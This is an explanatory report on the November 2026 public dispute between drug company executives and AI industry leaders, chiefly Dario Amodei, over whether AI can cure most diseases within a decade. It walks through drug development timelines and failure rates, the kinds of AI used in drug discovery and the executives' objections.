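# The November 2026 dispute between drug company leaders and technology leaders over whether AI will cure most diseases

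## How a medicine is developed and what the dispute is about

In November 2026 the leaders of several large drug companies publicly contradicted the leaders of the AI industry about how soon artificial intelligence will cure disease. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. During the company's first sale of shares to the public, he told investors that AI could make cancer one of the "relics of the past" within a decade, as Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). He also listed Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness, according to *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a hostile account by a long-standing critic of the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have made similar predictions. Executives at AstraZeneca, Vertex, Regeneron, Eli Lilly and Novartis replied that these predictions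 were wrong, or at least far too early. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis thinks AI is unlikely to cure cancer in five to ten years, as Stenlund reported in *Novartis vd* (2026). The executives argued that scientists understand too little of how the body works, that trials in people take years, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has yet to approve a drug that AI designed.

Each of these reasons concerns a different stage of developing a medicine. Ignorance of biology causes the most harm when a company chooses a drug's target, although the harm often becomes clear only years later. Trials take up most of the time after that, and approval comes last.

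### From an idea to a pharmacy

Suppose a small company wants to develop a medicine for a disease in which scar tissue slowly replaces healthy kidney tissue. The company and its drug are fictional, but the steps in developing it are the usual ones.

The company starts by choosing a drug target, which is the molecule, usually a protein, that the medicine will act on. Its biologists notice that people with an overactive form of a certain enzyme scar faster, and they bet that blocking the enzyme will slow the disease. Nobody can be sure they are right, because the evidence at this point comes from cells, mice and genetic records. How long this step takes is also hard to say, because the company is drawing on public research that began long before the company existed. *Timelines of translational science*, a study that traced new drugs back to the research underlying them, gives a median of 29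 years from the beginnings of that research to the first clinical trial, and 36 years to the first approval.

Next the chemists need a molecule that blocks the enzyme. Fortune (2026) repeats an estimate that there are around 10^60 possible compounds, so they cannot try them all. They screen a collection of existing compounds, find a few that stick weakly to the enzyme, and improve on those. In each design-make-test cycle, they design some variants, make them and measure how they behave. The molecule has to stick tightly to the enzyme without affecting other proteins, survive the stomach, reach the kidney and stay in the blood long enough to be taken as one pill a day. Improving one of these properties often makes another worse, so the chemists need many cycles.

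Novo Nordisk used to need around eight cycles of eight weeks each, or a bit more than a year, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Novartis used to take an average of three years to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, the specific molecule that a company picks for formal safety testing and then for trials in people. Both companies report that AI has since shortened the work. In this report's invented example, the drug candidate is called K-12. The discovery stage runs from the choice of target to the selection of K-12.

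Researchers then test K-12 in animals to find out whether it does in a living body what it did in a dish, and whether it is safe enough to give to a person. Companies usually test for both in more than one species. The time this takes varies a lot. For multiple sclerosis drugs, the median time from the first animal study to the first trial in patients was four years, according to *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* Some of that time would overlap with discovery, since chemists try early versions in animals too. Animals are also a rather poor guide to what happens in people. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, cite an estimate that animal tests pick up only 19% of serious side effects in humans. Several of them belong to organisations that campaign for or develop alternatives to animal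 testing, so they have a reason to stress the point. All the work so far, including discovery, is called preclinical because it comes before any testing in people.

Human trials usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, the company gives K-12 to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In Phase 2, the company gives it to perhaps a couple of hundred patients and looks for the first evidence that it affects the disease. Kidney patients care about staying off dialysis, but that can take years to observe, so a Phase 2 trial might measure protein in the urine instead. Such a substitute measure is called a surrogate endpoint. In Phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to K-12 or a comparison treatment to test whether the benefit holds up and whether rarer harms appear.

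The regulator then reviews the file and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. If they do, it grants approval, which is permission to sell the drug for that use. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average times for the decade to 2020 of 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for the review.

Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea that acting on its target will treat the disease. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction, which *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses to interpret the record of AI-discovered drugs. If the overactive enzyme is a by-product of the scarring rather than its cause, K-12 could be safe and easy to take and still fail in Phase 2, and better chemistry would not prevent that.

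### How long it takes and how often it fails

By the usual figures, a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and nearly nine in ten fail in human trials. Reuters, as reprinted by Ya Libnan, takes the duration from PhRMA, the lobby group for large American drug companies. The biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO (2018), gives the same range, measured from the initial discovery of a potential molecule or approach to FDA approval.

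Other estimates of how long development takes differ mostly because they start counting at different points. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which covered just nine companies, timed the same set of biologics (medicines that living cells produce) in two ways. The median time to approval was 13.5 years from the manufacturer's first financing, but only 7.9 years from the start of Phase 1. The health data firm IQVIA counts from patent filing to launch. Its yearly averages ranged from 10 years and 8 months to 17 years and 7 months, partly because some companies patent a molecule and then set it aside.

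Estimates of development time also end at different stages. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives a median of 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs, but this covers only the time until the company submits its application and excludes the regulator's review. A PhRMA (2021) brochure puts the trials alone at six to seven years. MIT Technology Review used seven years in its criticism of Amodei, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

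Averages and medians also differ, even for the same drugs. *Timelines of translational science* reports a median of 8 years from first trial to approval and an average of 9.4, with a range from 4 to 20. A few very slow drugs raise the average without changing the median. BIO (2021) gives a higher average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, calculated by adding the average times for each phase and the review. This sum probably overstates the time for some drugs, because companies sometimes merge or skip phases. Eight of the biologics in the small study had a combined Phase 1 and 2 or no Phase 1.

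These differences matter because Amodei's prediction has a ten-year deadline. A molecule that enters Phase 1 at the start of 2027 would reach pharmacies in 2035, before the deadline, if it took the 8-year median. It would arrive in the middle of 2037, after the deadline, if it took BIO's average. Both figures exclude the time needed to discover the molecule.

The clinical success rate is the share of drug candidates entering human trials that eventually win approval, so it excludes candidates that fail in the laboratory. Filipova and colleagues gathered 25 publications with such rates, going back to 1963. Average failure was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1980s, and rose to about 91% in the 2000s and 2010s. Failure was therefore about as common in the 2010s as in the 1960s, despite better biology and faster computers. Those tools may still have helped, because companies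 may have gone after harder diseases and regulators have become more demanding.

Other sources give both higher and lower success rates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites an average of 14%, with a range of 3% to 45% depending on the field and the type of drug. BIO's figure was 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Citeline, which sells data to the industry, counts each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, so a drug that fails against two cancers and works against a third adds two failures and one success. Estimates also vary with the database used. For roughly the 1990s, one source used by Filipova and colleagues implies a failure rate of 89% and another implies 81%. "Nearly nine in ten" is a fair summary of the failure rate, though slightly low on the newest data.

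On average, 77% of drug failures had what Filipova and colleagues class as biological reasons, mostly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. The underlying datasets vary a lot, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but biological reasons accounted for the larger share in every decade.

How much AI could raise the success rate of new medicines depends on where in development it helps. In an example with invented numbers, if half of all candidates pass Phase 1, 30% of those pass Phase 2, and 60% of the remainder pass Phase 3, the overall success rate is 9%, ignoring the few that the regulator rejects. If AI eliminated Phase 1 failures, the rate would rise to 18%, and more than four in five candidates would still fail.

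### The kinds of AI involved

People in this dispute use "AI" for several sorts of software that do quite different jobs.

Structure prediction models work out the shape of a protein, which is a chain of small units that folds up on itself. A drug often works by fitting into a pocket in the folded shape. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the units in the chain. With it, the chemists working on K-12 could have had a picture of the enzyme's pocket without months of laboratory work, but they would still have needed other evidence to judge whether the enzyme was worth blocking.

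Generative models generate new molecules, much as image generators produce new pictures. In late 2025, a Novartis team working on Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, used one to design 15 million potential compounds and then made about 60 of them in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). Pfizer also has a generative model, called FLOWR. These models are the main reason people talk about AI-designed drugs, meaning medicines whose molecules were mainly generated or chosen by machine learning. People disagree considerably about which drugs the term covers.

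Property prediction models can do much of the sorting needed to get from 15 million molecules to 60. They estimate how a molecule will behave, such as whether it will dissolve or poison the liver. One of them, PrOCTOR, predicts toxicity from features of both the molecule and its target. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* gives its score as 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to help rank candidates, but not nearly accurate enough to skip the safety tests. Related models are built to forecast whether a trial will succeed or a drug will win approval. The key predictors in one of these included trial outcomes, the sponsor's history and earlier approvals, so it is probably more useful to an investor than to a chemist deciding what to make next.

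The remaining kind is the language model, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, working as a research agent. Such an agent can read the literature, suggest a target, write and run the code for an analysis, use the specialised models above and plan the next experiment. Anthropic sells a version for scientists called Claude Science. Fortune (2026) reported on an interview in March in which Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, argued that most language models lack the nuance needed for biology and that the future lies in narrow prediction models like AlphaFold. The two approaches can be combined, however, since an agent can run the narrow models.

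For the invented kidney drug, structure prediction and generative models would be used almost entirely in the discovery stage. Property prediction would help there too, and again when the company plans its animal tests and first human dose. Language models can help at every step, including the routine ones. Pfizer uses AI to draft documents and to summarise thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs, according to Newsroom America. AI could also help to recruit trial participants and to decide sooner whether a treatment deserves further testing, according to a scientific review that Nordqvist describes in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026). The review warned that the tools need checking before anyone counts on the savings. Patients would still have to take K-12, and researchers would still have to wait to see how it affects their kidneys.

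## What technology leaders predicted

The predictions that the drug executives rejected go back at least to an October 2024 essay in which Amodei called his forecast a guess and attached several conditions. He has since repeated the forecast in posts, interviews and a video for investors. He stated it almost as an unconditional promise in the video, in November 2026.

### Amodei, from the essay to the share sale

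In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period starts only when someone builds "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and runs in so many copies that he compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could be built as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

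Amodei's hopes varied by disease, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). He expected medicine to eliminate most forms of cancer, though some rare or difficult ones might persist. For Alzheimer's disease he stressed prevention, because existing damage could be hard to undo. He discussed better treatments for heart disease, and curing or preventing most mental illnesses. He also expected doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. Amodei wrote that he had no rigorous method for making this list and that the details would almost certainly prove wrong.

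He later gave a version of the forecast to the American television programme *60 Minutes*, saying that AI might help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan, according to *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网科技).

On 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises, and wrote that this was "totally on us", according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

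Amodei criticised the slogan but kept the forecast. That same month he wrote that Anthropic hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" in biology and medicine, as quoted in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). On 28 August, The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported on a recent post in which he said AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years.

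He repeated the figure on 23 September, and this time the American business press reported it, including Mion (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. That headline omits an important condition. The Chinese news service Jiemian (界面新闻) reported in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years may be possible, hard as it sounds, if researchers can apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

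Amodei made the September remark while sharing the news that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic set around 950 AI agents to search a massive DNA database, and that they made the discovery mostly on their own. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's experts do not know what the new system does, so it is far from becoming a medicine and is fairly weak support for a forecast about most diseases.

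The strongest wording came on 10 November, when Anthropic began marketing its shares with a 42-minute video. Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as hoping for an "age of miracles" if "we do this right". He also tied the promise to safety, saying in the clip transcribed in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) that society will trust the company that "gets the risks right" to build the benefits.

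Amodei did not mention powerful AI in the video's sentence about the four diseases, so the deadline became a fixed date, November 2036 at the latest. In the essay, the deadline is ten years after powerful AI arrives. That is also 2036 if it arrives in 2026, the earliest date he gave there, but 2040 if it arrives in 2030.

Many people heard the claim second-hand. According to a post on X that Marcus reproduces, which had 2.45 million views, the four diseases "will be cured" in less than ten years. This is arguably weaker than what Amodei said, because doctors can cure many infections that are still common, whereas a disease that has become a relic has more or less gone.

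Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which the company first published with its original filing for the share sale. They wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and described it as "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. This list is longer than the one in the video, but the founders set no deadline and did not say the diseases would be cured.

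On 19 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, Amodei talked about his father, Riccardo, who had died of a disease that soon became far more curable. By Amodei's estimate, the cure rate rose to roughly 95% within three or four years of his father's death, according to Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*. Amodei said he believed AI could help scientists develop the next such treatment sooner. This is a much more modest claim than the prediction that AI will cure most diseases, because AI could bring many treatments forward by three or four years, and save many lives, without eliminating any disease.

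### Hassabis, Altman and Musk

Hassabis's prediction is broader than Amodei's because it covers every disease. According to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*, Hassabis has spoken of reaching the "end of disease", with cures for all illnesses within the next decade.

At the Indian Institute of Science, he also said that a new drug typically takes about ten years to develop and that AI could potentially cut this to months or even weeks, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. It is unclear which part of the process he meant. Ten years is roughly how long the whole process takes, including the years of trials, but Shrivastav takes him to mean drug discovery. Months or weeks would be more believable for discovery alone, but the saving would be smaller than it sounds, since discovery used to take Novartis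 about three years.

Hassabis acknowledged on the same occasion that predicting protein structures is only one part of making a medicine. For the rest, his longer-term proposal is a "virtual cell", a computer model that would predict what an intervention does before anyone tries it on a patient. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* that Hassabis hopes to use it to produce "dozens of drugs each year". Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company Hassabis founded, had no drug in human trials as of January 2026.

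Altman has been vaguer, writing on his blog in September 2025, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." This is hard to disprove because he wrote "maybe" and gave no date. Ten gigawatts of electricity would supply several million homes. Transformer cites an estimate that AI data centres worldwide already have 30 gigawatts, but Altman may have meant one company's computers working on one problem.

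Musk's prediction is more about access to treatment than about cures. According to Shrivastav, he has suggested that technology could eventually give everyone medical treatment as good as the US president's. That would be a huge improvement for most people in the world, but even the president's doctors cannot cure Alzheimer's disease.

Other technology leaders have set later deadlines. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, thinks AI may help conquer cancer within the lifetime of people alive now, according to 凤凰网科技. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and his wife, the doctor Priscilla Chan, fund research meant to help "cure, prevent, and manage disease by the end of the century", according to a16z's *Bio + Health* (2026). Their deadline is some 65 years later than Amodei's, and their goal includes managing diseases as well as curing them.

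### The argument for compressing decades into years

Amodei's essay contains the most complete argument for any of these forecasts. It comes down to five premises, the last of which he spells out only for mental illness:

1. Powerful AI will do nearly everything that biologists do, and its owners can run a great many copies in parallel.
2. A small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology.
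3. The supply of talented researchers is what mainly limits the rate of these discoveries, so AI could raise it at least tenfold.
4. Once the discoveries exist, treatments follow without much delay.
5. Another 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress would have cured most diseases.

If all five are true, most diseases become curable within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

Amodei says that people most often misunderstand his idea of AI doing a biologist's work. Sceptics tend to think of AI as a tool for analysing data, and point out that it cannot improve bad data or produce more of it. He imagines AI working more like the head of a laboratory, who invents methods, decides which experiments to run and has robots or human assistants run them. If AI can do that, it can also produce data.

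Most of the discoveries he has in mind are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR. He estimates that there is perhaps one major discovery of this kind a year, and that together they arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. He is a former biologist, and he does not derive these estimates from data.

He gives several reasons to think that talent is the constraint. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many successful projects were small or unfashionable. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once. He thinks AlphaFold already proves the principle, though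 only for a narrow tool in a narrow field.

The CRISPR example is a good one, and Claude's enzyme search is an attempt to repeat it, since the agents searched existing DNA records. But the example was chosen with hindsight. In 1990 nobody could have known which of the many odd features of bacteria deserved attention, and a more intelligent researcher might have spent years on the wrong ones. Scientists who make one great discovery also tend to get more money and better students, so skill may not fully explain why some of them go on to make more.

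The step from discoveries to treatments matters more for the ten-year deadline. Research before a first trial typically takes 29 years, and getting from that trial to approval takes another 8. If AI made only the research ten times as fast, the total would be about 11 years, slightly too long even if powerful AI existed today. Amodei's prediction therefore also requires faster trials, and he argues that drugs with large effects could complete them in about a year.

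The premise about ordinary progress gets the least attention, and it may be the weakest. Amodei writes that medicine was on track to cure or prevent most mental illness in the next 100 years without AI. For the other diseases, he mostly points to the 20th century's great achievements. But the lower end of his range is 50 years, and in the 50 years before his essay, starting in 1974, doctors became much better at treating heart disease and several cancers, yet none of the four diseases in the investor video went away. Biologists today have far better tools than in 1974, so the next 50 years may well go better than the last, though no one knows how much better.

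Amodei himself concedes many limits. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people can take decades. Biological data are often noisy, and the body is so complicated that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Regulation adds delay, much of which he considers unnecessary.

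He settled on a tenfold acceleration because of these limits. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times however clever they are, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Over longer periods, he expects AI to get around some of these limits, for instance by developing cell experiments that can replace slower ones in animals.

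Some people who share his optimism think the missing data will delay cures for some diseases much longer than for others. Fidji Simo co-founded ChronicleBio, which is trying to build data resources for complex chronic diseases, so she has an interest in the question. She is especially hopeful about cancer because decades of investment have produced large datasets on genes, tissue, scans and patients' outcomes, according to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. She said much of that groundwork does not yet exist for complex chronic diseases.

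### What it would mean to cure most diseases

People who agree about the science can still disagree about whether a prediction has come true, because a disease can count as cured at several points: when researchers find a treatment that works, when a regulator approves it, when the patients who need it can get it, or when hardly anyone has the disease any more. Decades can pass between the first point and the last.

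Amodei draws part of this distinction himself, writing that "it is one thing to develop a cure for a disease" and another to eradicate it from the world. He is less confident about getting treatments to people in poor countries than about inventing them, and he mentions corruption and patients' mistrust among the obstacles. Elsewhere in the essay he hopes that disease will one day sound to today's children the way "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". Of those three, only smallpox has been eradicated, through vaccination. Plague still occurs, and doctors treat it with antibiotics. Scurvy, caused by a lack of vitamin C, is easy to prevent, but a few people still get it.

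"Most" is ambiguous too, because it could refer to the number of diseases or the number of deaths they cause. Many of the thousands of rare diseases come from a single faulty gene. Transformer contrasts diseases with a single molecular cause, such as cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia, with cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, which have no single cause. Noncommunicable diseases, including cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes, account for 74% of deaths worldwide, according to OpenAI. A gene-editing method that fixed thousands of inherited disorders could therefore cure most diseases by number and barely change how many people die each year. A cure for heart disease would prevent many deaths but barely change the number of diseases cured. Counting diseases is also difficult, because even "cancer" covers more than 200 of them.

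Amodei presumably means to include the big killers, since he keeps naming them. The table gives the most natural reading of each prediction.

| Prediction | Time limit | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Medicine cures, prevents or nearly eliminates most diseases, with poorer countries perhaps lagging |
| Amodei, remark, September 2026 | 5 to 10 years | Treatments that cure most diseases exist |
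| Amodei, investor video, November 2026 | Less than 10 years | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness have all but gone |
| Founders' letter to investors, 2026 | None attached | Cures for major diseases are within reach |
| Hassabis, "end of disease" | About 10 years | A cure exists for every illness |
| Altman, blog, September 2025 | None | AI finds a way to cure cancer |
| Musk | "Eventually" at best | Everyone gets the best available care |

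Cancer kills more than 188,000 people every week, according to Transformer. The predictions set different standards for success against it. Altman's could come true in a laboratory without any patient being cured. The essay allows some rare cancers to remain. For cancer to be a relic by November 2036, treatments for nearly all of its roughly 200 forms would have to pass trials and reach patients everywhere, including in countries that cannot afford today's drugs. Doctors also need time to confirm a cure. If the test is five years without the cancer coming back, a patient who counts as cured in November 2036 must be in remission by November 2031.

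The essay and the video are hard to reconcile on Alzheimer's disease. If a regulator approved a perfect preventive drug in 2034 and every older person took it, new cases would stop, which would fully meet the hope in the essay. But millions of people would already have the disease, and many of them would still be living with it in 2036 unless doctors could undo the damage. Making Alzheimer's a relic by then would also require a way to repair the brain.

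Depression raises a different problem, because it is still very common even though regulators approved treatments long ago that help many patients and are widely available in rich countries. Better drugs alone might not change that. In the essay, Amodei expected AI to "vastly improve treatments for, or even cure, most mental illness". In the video, he dropped both the word "most" and the alternative of better treatment. Researchers would also need years to confirm a cure, because doctors diagnose depression from symptoms, and episodes often end by themselves and come back later. They would have to follow people long after treatment stopped to tell a cure from a long gap between episodes.

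## What drug company leaders said in November 2026

The drug company leaders were responding to more than one prediction. Three had appeared in a Wall Street Journal report by 5 November, five days before Anthropic released its video for investors, so they cannot have been responding to Amodei's line about "relics of the past". The others spoke after the video, and one replied to it directly.

### Soriot, Leiden and Yancopoulos in early November

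Pascal Soriot, the chief executive of AstraZeneca, was the mildest of the three. He said that diseases and biology are complicated and that it may be a little premature to say AI will cure cancer, according to *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese summary of the Journal's report. Amodei had criticized the slogan about as strongly in August, when he wrote that most people found it deceptive.

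Jeff Leiden, Vertex's executive chairman and former chief executive, was much blunter. He said about 50 AI companies had analysed Vertex's data on some 10,000 compounds without producing a usable drug. He concluded that AI does not work on its own and that, in Vertex's experience, the companies claiming otherwise were wrong, according to *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

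Regeneron's *George's Five Principles for Radical Innovation* lists George Yancopoulos as a co-founder of the company and its co-chairman, president and chief scientific officer. According to 东方财富网, he told the Journal that AI will not miraculously turn up and tell researchers what to do, and that it will not cut 15 years to 5. He presumably meant the time it takes to develop a drug, since 15 years is the top of the usual range.

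Even if Yancopoulos is right about this, Amodei could still be right about the date. If AI cut development time from 15 years to 9, a project that started in November 2026 would win approval in late 2035, a year before Amodei's deadline. But there would be no time for a second attempt, and about nine in ten drug candidates currently fail in human trials. To meet the deadline with nine-year projects, companies would have to start an enormous number of them at once or fail far less often.

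### Which prediction Leiden was rejecting

Accounts differ on which claim Leiden rejected. According to 金融界, Amodei said in September that curing most human diseases in 5 to 10 years is possible, and Leiden dismissed this as complete nonsense. 东方财富网 reports that he rejected claims such as "AI will cure 90% of human diseases", and does not mention Amodei or a deadline. 金融界 labels its article as AI-generated, which is a reason for caution. However, the two sites agree about the 50 companies and the 10,000 compounds, and 金融界's version of Amodei's remark matches what the Chinese press reported in September.

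Both accounts may well be right. None of Amodei's reported predictions includes the 90% figure, so Leiden may have been loosely paraphrasing what people in the AI industry say. The September remark is the nearest real example.

If Leiden meant only that AI does not work on its own, he hardly contradicted Amodei, whose September remark was conditional on researchers being able to apply AI at every stage of their work. If he meant that AI will never cure 90% of diseases, he went further than any of the other executives, and a few disappointing years with 50 companies would be weak evidence for that claim.

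An article Leiden wrote later in the month, *Vertex's executive chairman* (Leiden, 2026), suggests where his doubts come from. He wrote that by the time he joined Vertex in 2009, the company had spent two decades and a great deal of money on 20 research programmes. They had produced one breakthrough drug, which a competitor's better treatment made obsolete after two and a half years. When the company looked into why drugs fail so often, it found that scientists could usually make a molecule that hit its target, but "they had chosen the wrong target in the first place".

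Vertex then limited itself to diseases where genetic evidence or existing drugs had already shown that the target matters. It walked away from everything else, including promising discoveries and acquisitions. Leiden's article puts its success rate in trials at over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry. (The industry figure is on the generous side, since most of the estimates of the clinical success rate are below 15%.)

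If Leiden is right about targets, software that designs better molecules will do little for diseases nobody understands unless AI also helps choose the targets. But Vertex owes some of its success to turning down diseases without a validated target, which anyone who wants to cure most diseases cannot do. Its record is good evidence that targets matter, but it shows little about how quickly researchers, with or without AI, could find good ones for the diseases Vertex avoids.

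### Ricks, Narasimhan and Boshoff after the video

The day after the video came out, the journalist Meg Tirrell posted Amodei's sentence about the four diseases on X and asked "bio folks" for their opinion. David Ricks, chairman and chief executive of Eli Lilly, replied that evening in a post that Marcus reproduces: "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely."

Ricks gave two reasons. He compared what scientists know of biology to a map that is still mostly "a blank page". He also called randomised trials in people "the long pole in the tent", business slang for the slowest part of a project, which determines when the project finishes. He added that he was excited about AI in his industry but that progress would probably be "steady and incremental".

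On its own, "not likely" would be a fairly weak denial, because Amodei had named four diseases and all four would have to disappear. If each had an independent, even chance of disappearing within the decade, the chance of all four disappearing would be about 6%. The real chances are not independent, since the same advances in AI would help with all four, so the combined chance should be higher. A person could therefore be very optimistic about AI and still agree with Ricks's first sentence. His last sentence is harder to reconcile with such optimism, because steady, incremental progress is close to the opposite of Amodei's "compressed 21st century".

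Others who replied to the prediction were harsher than Ricks. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible", though he said he was very optimistic about what AI would do for health. Constantin reported that the German politician Karl Lauterbach, a former health minister, also called the timeline impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a small cancer drug company, thought trials alone made a cure in under a decade very hard. In the thread that Marcus quotes, Kirchuk suggested the more modest goal of making advanced cancer a chronic disease that people live with, as many now live with HIV. That would save a huge number of lives, but it would not eliminate cancer.

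Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, told the Financial Times on 23 November that he thought AI was unlikely to cure cancer within five to ten years. He thought the technology industry underestimates how complicated it is to develop a drug and overestimates how much scientists know about the body. He estimated that they understand roughly 5% of what goes on in it. According to Stenlund, he contrasted this with computer code and language, which people understand far better, so AI models can learn and predict more in those areas. He also said that new drugs would still have to be tested in animals and people.

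Some headlines overstated Narasimhan's certainty. Stenlund's article reports him saying that AI will *probably* not cure cancer in that time, but its headline drops the "probably". The Hebrew headline of *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות* (קאהאן, 2026) also drops it, and presents the statement that AI will not cure cancer within a decade as a quotation. A headline about Amodei's September forecast had similarly left out its condition. Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought the two men had made confident, opposite predictions, when Amodei had said "possible" and Narasimhan "unlikely".

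Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review for an article published in early December that the company already uses AI "for everything" and that it is helping, though gradually. "This isn't solved in a day by AI," he said, as Newsroom America quotes him. "For us, it's creeping into everything we are doing every day."

Boshoff's remark does not contradict Amodei or anyone else, because nobody had predicted that AI would solve drug development in a day. The magazine, not Boshoff, called curing humanity's diseases in under a decade impossible, so he does not belong among the executives who rejected the prediction. Still, his picture of AI gradually entering daily work is much less dramatic than Amodei's.

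### How much each of them denied

An executive who rejects these predictions could mean that AI will never cure most diseases, that it cannot do so without a lot of human help, or that it will take longer than ten years. The table sorts the statements by these three meanings.

| Speaker | Post | Date of report | Claim he was discussing | What he denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal Soriot | Chief executive, AstraZeneca | By 5 November | AI will cure cancer | That it is time to say so |
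| Jeff Leiden | Executive chairman, Vertex | By 5 November | AI will cure most, or 90%, of diseases | The claim as a whole, and that AI works on its own |
| George Yancopoulos | President and chief scientific officer, Regeneron | By 5 November | AI will direct research and greatly speed it up | That AI can tell researchers what to do, and that 15 years will become 5 |
| David Ricks | Chairman and chief executive, Eli Lilly | 11 November | Four diseases will be gone in under ten years | The timetable |
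| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive, Novartis | 23 November | AI will cure cancer in 5 to 10 years | The timetable |
| Chris Boshoff | Chief scientific officer, Pfizer | Early December | AI is changing drug development | That the change is sudden |

Soriot, Ricks, Narasimhan and Yancopoulos objected to the timetable, and Yancopoulos also objected to the idea that AI could run the research. Leiden was the only one who may have meant that AI will never cure most diseases, and only one of the two accounts of what he said supports that reading.

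Disputing only the date is still a significant disagreement, because the date is most of what makes Amodei's prediction unusual. Without it, he would be predicting roughly what Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan hope for by the end of the century, and several of the drug executives might readily agree with that. The date also matters a lot to patients, since someone who has Alzheimer's disease today will probably not benefit from a cure in 2060.

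The objection that AI cannot work alone is harder to assess, because the AI that heads a laboratory in Amodei's essay may have human assistants too. Leiden and Yancopoulos clearly disagree with Amodei about who should be in charge, but they don't object to AI as an assistant. Anthropic published an example of help they could accept at about the same time as the Journal's report. Claude helped a research team work out the structure of a version of the vault, a large, hollow protein particle, that the team had built in cells without a nucleus. Claude's help also cut one purification step from about three days to 90 minutes, according to 金融界. Scientists discovered vaults in 1986 and still do not know what they are for, so Ricks could fairly cite the same example to support his point about the blank page.

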